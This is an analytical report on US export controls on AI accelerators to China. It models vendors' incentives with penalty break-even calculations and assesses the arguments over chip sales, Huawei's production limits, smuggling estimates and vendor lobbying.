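At Nvidia's latest gross margin of 74.8 per cent, a $30 million order would bring in about $22.4 million in gross profit. Gross margin excludes research and administrative costs, which is appropriate here because Nvidia pays those whether or not it accepts one more order.

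- Profit: 0.748 × $30 million = $22.4 million
- Civil maximum: 2 × $30 million = $60 million
- Break-even probability: 22.4 ÷ 60 = 37.4 per cent

On average, the sale is profitable unless the vendor has at least a 37.4 per cent chance of receiving the maximum penalty. This break-even probability is half the profit margin, because the penalty is twice the transaction value. It is the same for orders of any size, since profit and penalty both grow in proportion to the order.

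This assumes that the vendor keeps the profit even when it is caught. If it also has to give up the profit, the break-even probability falls to G ÷ (G + F). The next table gives both versions. For AMD, it uses the 54 per cent margin that the company reported for the second quarter (AMD, 2026). The third row assumes a server maker with a 10 per cent margin, slightly below Supermicro's in its 2025 financial year.

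| Vendor | Gross margin | Break-even probability if it keeps the profit | If it loses the profit too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 74.8% | 37.4% | 27.2% |
| AMD | 54% | 27% | 21.3% |
| Server maker | 10% | 5% | 4.8% |

The same law deters a server maker much more than a chip designer, because a server maker passes most of the price on to its suppliers but can owe a penalty of twice the full price.

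Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected. At that rate, penalties would deter the server maker but not Nvidia or AMD. If the chipmakers also lost their profit, penalties would deter AMD but not quite Nvidia. But p in the formula should be the chance that the vendor itself has to pay, which must be lower than the chance of detection. In public American smuggling cases, prosecutors have mostly charged resellers, brokers and individual employees. If the authorities detect a quarter of diversions and penalise the vendor in one in five of those, p is only 5 per cent, and the server maker roughly breaks even.

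Delay weakens the penalty further. Applied Materials settled in 2026 over shipments that had begun about five years earlier. For a company that could earn 10 per cent a year on its money, a $60 million penalty due in five years is equivalent to about $37 million today. With that delay, Nvidia's break-even probability would rise from 37 to 60 per cent.

### What the formula leaves out

A fall in share price can cost a company more than a BIS penalty. Gerut reports that Supermicro's shares fell by 33 per cent on the day after the indictment of its co-founder became public, although prosecutors had not charged the company. Supermicro lost several billion dollars in market value, far more than the roughly $250 million it would have earned on $2.5 billion of servers at a 10 per cent margin.

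Nvidia's shares fell by 7.8 per cent on 4 December 2026 after the company said it would miss the deadline for its quarterly report, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). At the $4.5 trillion market value that Fortune had reported a year earlier, a fall of that size would cost shareholders about $350 billion. Investors were reacting to the late report and weak internal controls, not to an export penalty. Cadence's shares rose after it announced its guilty plea, because it published strong results on the same day. Shareholders seem to fear uncertainty about a company's management more than a fine of known size.

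A vendor that loses BIS's trust may also lose licences. That threat matters most to a company that expects to sell a lot under licence, so it weakened for Nvidia when the company stopped shipping to China. It remains strong for sales to Malaysia, Singapore and the other countries for which the November 2026 rule requires licences.

The risk of prison gives individuals a reason to refuse illegal sales, since no bonus makes up for a long sentence. But commission can reward an employee for arranging a sale that isn't worth the risk to the company. A sales manager on a 1 per cent commission would earn $300,000 this year from the $30 million order, while any civil penalty would fall on the shareholders several years later, when the manager may work somewhere else.

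The biggest omission in comparing revenue with penalties may be that chips are scarce. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026), Colette Kress said on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply. If Nvidia refuses a suspicious order for Blackwell chips, it can sell them to the next customer in the queue at about the same price. It therefore gains almost nothing from the forbidden sale, and even a small risk of a penalty should deter it. Smugglers earn a premium on chips in China, but the vendor receives its usual price. This argument does not apply to a product that only Chinese customers want, such as the H20, or if supply catches up with demand.

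Nvidia also has a financial interest in some of its customers. According to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), Kress told investors that Nvidia would keep investing in newer cloud companies and providing guarantees for them, subject to conditions such as the customer having its financing in place. A vendor that has invested in a customer or guaranteed its debts should have easier access to the customer's accounts, but it also stands to lose more than an order if it cuts the customer off.

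### Breaking the law or asking too little

The formula applies to a vendor that knows a sale is illegal, but a vendor that doesn't know has to decide whether to inquire. Where a rule depends on the seller's knowledge, an inquiry can force the vendor to refuse a sale it could otherwise have made lawfully.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the buyer of the $30 million order is a front for a Chinese company, and that a thorough inquiry costs $50,000 and would certainly reveal it. For a chip designer with Nvidia's margin, the inquiry has an expected cost of $2.24 million in lost profit (10 per cent of $22.4 million) plus the $50,000. If the vendor does not inquire, the authorities might have a 25 per cent chance of detecting the diversion, and then a 10 per cent chance of proving that the vendor had knowledge. The expected penalty is:

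0.10 × 0.25 × 0.10 × $60 million = $150,000

The vendor would spend about $2.3 million to avoid a risk worth $150,000. But if it could sell the same chips to somebody else, the inquiry would cost only $50,000 and would be worth making. These probabilities are invented, but the result does not depend much on their exact values. A vendor with other buyers waiting has much more reason to investigate than one that needs the sale.

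The public evidence about the large vendors is more consistent with a weak incentive to check customers than with a decision to break the law. Nvidia seems to have checked too little on Megaspeed and on what partners were selling to it, but the Attorney General has said that prosecutors found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia. Because chips were scarce, more careful checks should have cost Nvidia little in lost sales, so money alone does not explain the failure. Nvidia may have put more effort into growth than into checking customers.

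Nvidia admitted in its notice about the late quarterly report that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*). Inquisitr adds that managers had not reported their relationships as company policy requires. The admission concerned Nvidia's controls over financial reporting and is not evidence of an export violation. The company found no resulting errors in its published accounts, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026). But a junior employee who sees senior managers ignore one compliance policy may hesitate to delay a large order when another policy requires it.

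In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse individuals of deliberate crimes, but the company itself may only have asked too few questions about its customer. According to the indictment, the Southeast Asian buyer was Supermicro's eleventh-largest customer in the 2024 financial year, accounting for $99.7 million of revenue, before its total purchases grew to $2.5 billion. That growth should have led Supermicro to find out what the customer was doing with its purchases. Gerut notes that Supermicro's compliance team began an audit in late 2024, but one of the defendants allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor to carry it out.

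### Proposals to change the incentives

Congress could make vendors strictly liable for diversion, so that a vendor would pay whenever its chips reached a forbidden user, whether or not it had known. The law already imposes strict liability for licence requirements that depend on the destination. Extending it to later resales would remove the advantage of ignorance. In the example above, the expected penalty would rise tenfold to $1.5 million, because BIS would no longer have to prove knowledge. For a vendor with no other buyer, that is still less than the $2.3 million cost of the inquiry.

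The objection is that a chip designer would have to pay for the acts of a fourth or fifth owner whom it could not have identified. It might refuse to supply small companies, or whole countries, and it would have a strong reason not to tell BIS about diversions it discovered. A negligence standard, like the "reasonable person" test that BIS proposed in 2004, would avoid some of these problems by penalising only vendors that failed to make sensible checks, but BIS and the vendors would argue over what counts as sensible.

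Raising fines, which looks like the simplest remedy, has drawbacks. If the chance of a penalty is 5 per cent, the fine would have to be about 15 times the value of the sale to remove Nvidia's profit in the basic calculation. For the $30 million order, that is roughly $450 million. A fine that large could bankrupt a server maker that had made one bad sale, and a court might find it unconstitutionally excessive. BIS might also hesitate to impose it on a company whose chips the rest of the American economy needs. A penalty that took account of the vendor's margin would be fairer to server makers, although companies can shift profits between subsidiaries to make the margin on a sale look smaller.

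Rewards for whistleblowers would raise the chance of detection without requiring many more investigators. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would pay people who report export violations 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fine. For a penalty the size of Applied Materials', the reward would be $25 million to $76 million, enough to outweigh most commissions and the risk of losing a job. Vendors can reasonably object that employees might take a suspicion straight to the government, or wait for a violation to grow, when an early internal report could have stopped the shipment. Rewards also attract false tips that BIS staff have to examine. And they may do little to encourage reports from a warehouse worker in Malaysia or Taiwan who fears local retaliation and has never heard of the scheme.

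BIS could use more staff for that reason and for its own inspections. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Doubling the chance of a penalty from 5 to 10 per cent would deter as much as doubling the fine, without punishing honest mistakes more harshly. Even a large increase in the $55 million enforcement budget would be small compared with the value of the chips. But new inspectors need years of experience and the cooperation of foreign governments. They also need superiors who act promptly on what they find. In the Megaspeed case, 17 months passed between the end-use check and the Entity List decision.

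## Do chip sales to China help or harm US security?

Vendors and their critics both say they want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Vendors argue that selling AI chips to Chinese companies keeps them dependent on American technology and takes customers away from Chinese chip designers. Critics reply that American chips give China computing power its own industry can't yet supply. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how many chips China can make, how badly its AI companies need more, and whether sales of American chips have slowed its efforts to replace them.

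### What the vendors argue

Huang testified to senators on 3 December that the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He added that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. He did not ask to sell more to China, and said that the government sets policy. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* quotes an earlier, much blunter remark that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, which would mean that controls could delay it only briefly.

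The case for selling widely depends largely on software. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and their fixes and improvements make Nvidia's chips more useful to everyone else. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's Ascend accelerators, they will do that work for Huawei, which could later offer a well-supported alternative in other countries. In its August 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia warned investors that its difficulty in selling to Chinese data centres was already helping competitors win customers and developers, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that countries unable to get American technology would adopt something else, which might be worse at first but would improve with use.

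Vendors also say that foreign sales pay for research. The Boston Consulting Group warned in 2020 that a complete ban on sales to China could cost American chip companies 37 per cent of their revenue and force them to cut research. That has not happened to Nvidia, whose revenue doubled in a year while its Chinese business shrank to almost nothing. Nvidia now earns enough gross profit in about two weeks to cover the $12.9 billion it spent on research in the year that ended in January 2025. The argument is stronger for AMD, which spent about $6.5 billion on research in 2024, a quarter of its revenue. At an assumed price of $15,000 each, the 300,000 chips it had permission to sell to China would bring in roughly $2.4 billion of gross profit before the tariff.

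Huang told CNN in July 2025 that China's military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time.

Some researchers who don't sell chips agree with parts of this argument. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips will push it to develop its own more effectively. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) would rather restrict the machines that make advanced chips, because China will find them much harder to replace.

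### What opponents argue

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a response to the December 2025 H200 announcement, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. On this view, China has the engineers, electricity and data it needs for AI but not enough chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls the chip shortage the most significant threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

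Senators of both parties take this side. Tim Scott, a Republican, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. Nvidia would say the same, so her remark doesn't settle whether sales to civilian companies lead to such military use.

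Chip sales to China can help its military in two ways. First, a civilian buyer may pass chips on or rent them out to military users. Purchases of Nvidia accelerators by universities on the Entity List show that some military researchers use American chips despite the risk Huang described. Second, sales can free up Chinese chips for the military even when every buyer obeys the rules, and checks on buyers cannot prevent this. A cloud company that receives 75,000 H200s needs fewer of Huawei's Ascend chips, which leaves more for customers that American vendors cannot lawfully supply.

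Some AI companies favour controls too. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, and it competes with other buyers for scarce accelerators, so it has a commercial interest in the controls, as Nvidia does in relaxing them.

### Selling older chips under conditions

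The Trump administration has taken a position between the two. It allows sales of the H200 under licence but excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reasoning to CNBC in July 2025, when the chip in question was the weaker H20. He said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology, but only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

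By December, officials were also worried about Huawei. Bloomberg reported that they thought Huawei could make a few million Ascend 910C accelerators in 2026, and that they saw less risk in selling the H200 because Huawei already had comparable systems. According to Tom's Hardware, McGuire's report contradicts this view of Huawei as an imminent threat to Nvidia.

The compromise has some merit, because American companies keep a lead of at least one generation and the government can stop issuing licences if the policy goes wrong. But the administration judges a chip's age by what Nvidia sells to Americans, while the benefit to China depends on what a Chinese company could otherwise buy. The H200 is old compared with the chips Nvidia sells to Americans, but it has about twice the processing speed of the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best accelerator of 2026, and a fifth more memory bandwidth.

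Congress may soon write much of this compromise into law. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but leave the H200 under case-by-case review.

### How many accelerators can China make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their total computing power would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the ends of Epoch's confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei, the figure rises only to 6 per cent. Perry World House puts it below 1 per cent, but it counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of all Huawei's American competitors.

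Memory is the main bottleneck. Epoch breaks down Huawei's production for 2026 by the memory each chip uses:

| Accelerator | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

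About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

These estimates depend on knowing who supplies the memory, which outsiders don't fully know. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that Huawei ships high-bandwidth memory under its own name without identifying the source, although no Chinese manufacturer yet makes it in volume. Epoch's main measure also leaves out memory bandwidth, on which Huawei does better. Multiplying Epoch's unit estimates by each chip's bandwidth still gives Huawei only about 8 per cent of Nvidia's total at most, assuming every Nvidia chip has the B300's 8 terabytes per second.

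Other Chinese designers don't make much difference. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 accelerators in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that the company needs production capacity at SMIC, the foundry that also makes Huawei's chips. SMIC is already running at 98 per cent of capacity, according to a Maybank analyst cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's worldwide output, but comparing it with the licensed sales is more useful for judging sales to China. BIS had approved about 879,000 accelerators by May. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and an MI325X as 1.3, so if most of the approvals were for these models, full delivery would have given China at least as much computing power as Huawei will make all year. The officials who expected Huawei to make millions of 910Cs seem to have greatly overestimated it, and on that basis licensed sales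 that could have doubled China's new supply of computing power.

### How far does the shortage hold back Chinese AI companies?

Chinese companies say they need more chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that reduced access to advanced computing power could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Alibaba's chief executive said a day later that the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Kok and colleagues also report that DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. Executives may find export controls a convenient excuse for slow progress, but these waits and the high prices that Chinese buyers pay for H200s also suggest a shortage.

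The chip shortage has not kept Chinese models far behind American ones. *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (AFP, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as "creeping ever closer" to their American rivals. If the gap is closing, vendors can fairly question what the controls have achieved.

The success of Chinese models is weak evidence that well-enforced controls would fail, because Chinese companies have had plenty of restricted chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power, while only about 40,000 licensed H200s have been delivered to the mainland. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the power consumption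 of H200 servers, that would be about 1.2 million chips, more than most estimates of smuggling.

The remote-access rule will be a better test. Overseas data centres supply about 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, according to an analyst at Hutong Research. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this overseas capacity would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase is twice what Huawei will produce in 2026. If BIS can enforce the rule, Chinese companies will lose far more computing power than they lost when Nvidia stopped shipping the H200.

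Maybank's analyst expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best with the limits because they invested early in data centres in China, while start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent computing power from competitors. China's largest AI projects might continue much as before, but with fewer companies able to attempt them.

### Have American sales slowed China's switch to its own chips?

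China was trying to replace foreign chips before the 2022 controls. Its "Made in China 2025" plan dates from 2015, and Washington gave China another reason in 2019 by cutting Huawei off from American technology. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. Resuming sales of one or two Nvidia chip models is unlikely to end this effort.

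Selling US chips to China might still have slowed Chinese chipmakers down. Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them, and Hutong estimates that Nvidia still had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025. In October 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that, based on the company's own data, its Ascend chips appeared to have overtaken Nvidia's in China, though he gave no market shares. Huawei says it has installed more than 1,000 large systems built from its Ascend 910C chips. DeepSeek has released software that lets developers use the same programming interface for Nvidia and Ascend chips, which makes switching easier. Tech Policy Press argues that US export controls helped convince Chinese companies that they had to build on domestic hardware.

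This is the best evidence for the vendors, but it supports only part of their argument. Huawei gained customers and developers when Chinese buyers lost access to Nvidia, but in 2026 it can't make enough chips for the customers it has. Xu said that supply fell far short of Chinese demand and that Huawei had no plans for a full expansion abroad. Prices quoted for the 950DT rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, mainly because memory became more expensive. More orders would do little to increase production while Huawei lacks memory and SMIC lacks advanced machines. A ban on accelerators therefore seems unlikely to create a Chinese competitor that takes over Nvidia's markets outside China in the next few years.

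The vendors' argument gets stronger after 2028. Epoch expects China to make much more high-bandwidth memory by then, and Huawei's software will have had several more years of use. But Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. That forecast assumes that China still cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, a restriction that both ITIF and McGuire support. He also supports the MATCH Act, which would extend the ban to all immersion lithography machines, the best chipmaking tools China can still buy.

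The sales that the United States has permitted since December 2025 are the closest thing to a direct test, but China's limits on H200 purchases largely prevented them from working as intended. A vendor could argue that China had learned from years of sudden American bans not to depend on Nvidia, and that a steadier policy might have worked. But the United States can't now offer China a guarantee that the next administration or Congress will honour. Another Brookings commentary concludes that the United States has already lost the Chinese market, in which case selling H200s will not win it back.

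That commentary mainly warns that extending controls to third countries would do little except isolate American companies. The vendors have a better case here than on China, because a Malaysian or Brazilian customer has no part in the dispute and may eventually look elsewhere if it waits months for a licence. At least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries in South-East Asia since the November rule, according to Maybank's analyst. For now these customers can't easily turn to Huawei, which gives BIS some time to speed up its licensing.

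### Should the companies that apply the rules help to write them?

Vendors have lobbied hard against these rules. *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push* (Bowell, 2026) reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run a $10 million campaign against restrictions on sales to China. Nvidia earns about $10 million in gross profit from selling 450 H200s. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the annual defence bill, including the AI Overwatch Act.

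An earlier dispute concerned the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to give American buyers priority. Before exporting advanced accelerators to China and other countries of concern, a vendor would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American customers first and that the export would not delay their orders. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the defence bill in October 2025. Microsoft and Anthropic, which would have benefited as buyers, supported it. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve others and that the proposal would restrict competition worldwide. Huang said the proposal would harm the United States even more than the AI Diffusion Rule. Negotiators dropped the proposal that December.

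A year later, Huang told the Senate that America should always have access to the most advanced chips first, which was the purpose of the bill he had opposed. The two positions are compatible if he objected only to the method. A right of first refusal could delay every export, even of a chip such as the H20 that few Americans wanted. In its January 2026 rule, BIS adopted a milder version that requires vendors to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. Still, a vendor can easily support a principle in a hearing while lobbying against a rule that would enforce it.

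A company can lobby openly against a rule and still follow it carefully, as banks and drug companies routinely do. American companies have a constitutional right to petition the government, and BIS needs their technical knowledge.

The conflict is more serious when a vendor lobbies with evidence from its own compliance work. As Grunewald points out, Huang spent years saying there was no evidence of chip smuggling while campaigning to sell more chips to China. A thorough audit that found diverted servers would have lost Nvidia a customer and weakened its case in Washington. The same problem affects licence applications, where Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low every time. Officials who rely on those ratings are trusting companies that want the licence and have already argued publicly that the risk is small.

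The roles can overlap inside a company, as they did for Teter, who helped lead Nvidia's campaign against tighter rules and, as general counsel, was also one of the executives responsible for managing its legal risks. Nvidia's new chief compliance officer could separate the two jobs, as long as nobody involved in lobbying can overrule the officer or decide what the company tells BIS about diversion. BIS could also depend less on vendors by collecting shipment and installation records directly from server makers and data centres. It would then have its own figures on diversion the next time a vendor argued that a rule was unnecessary.
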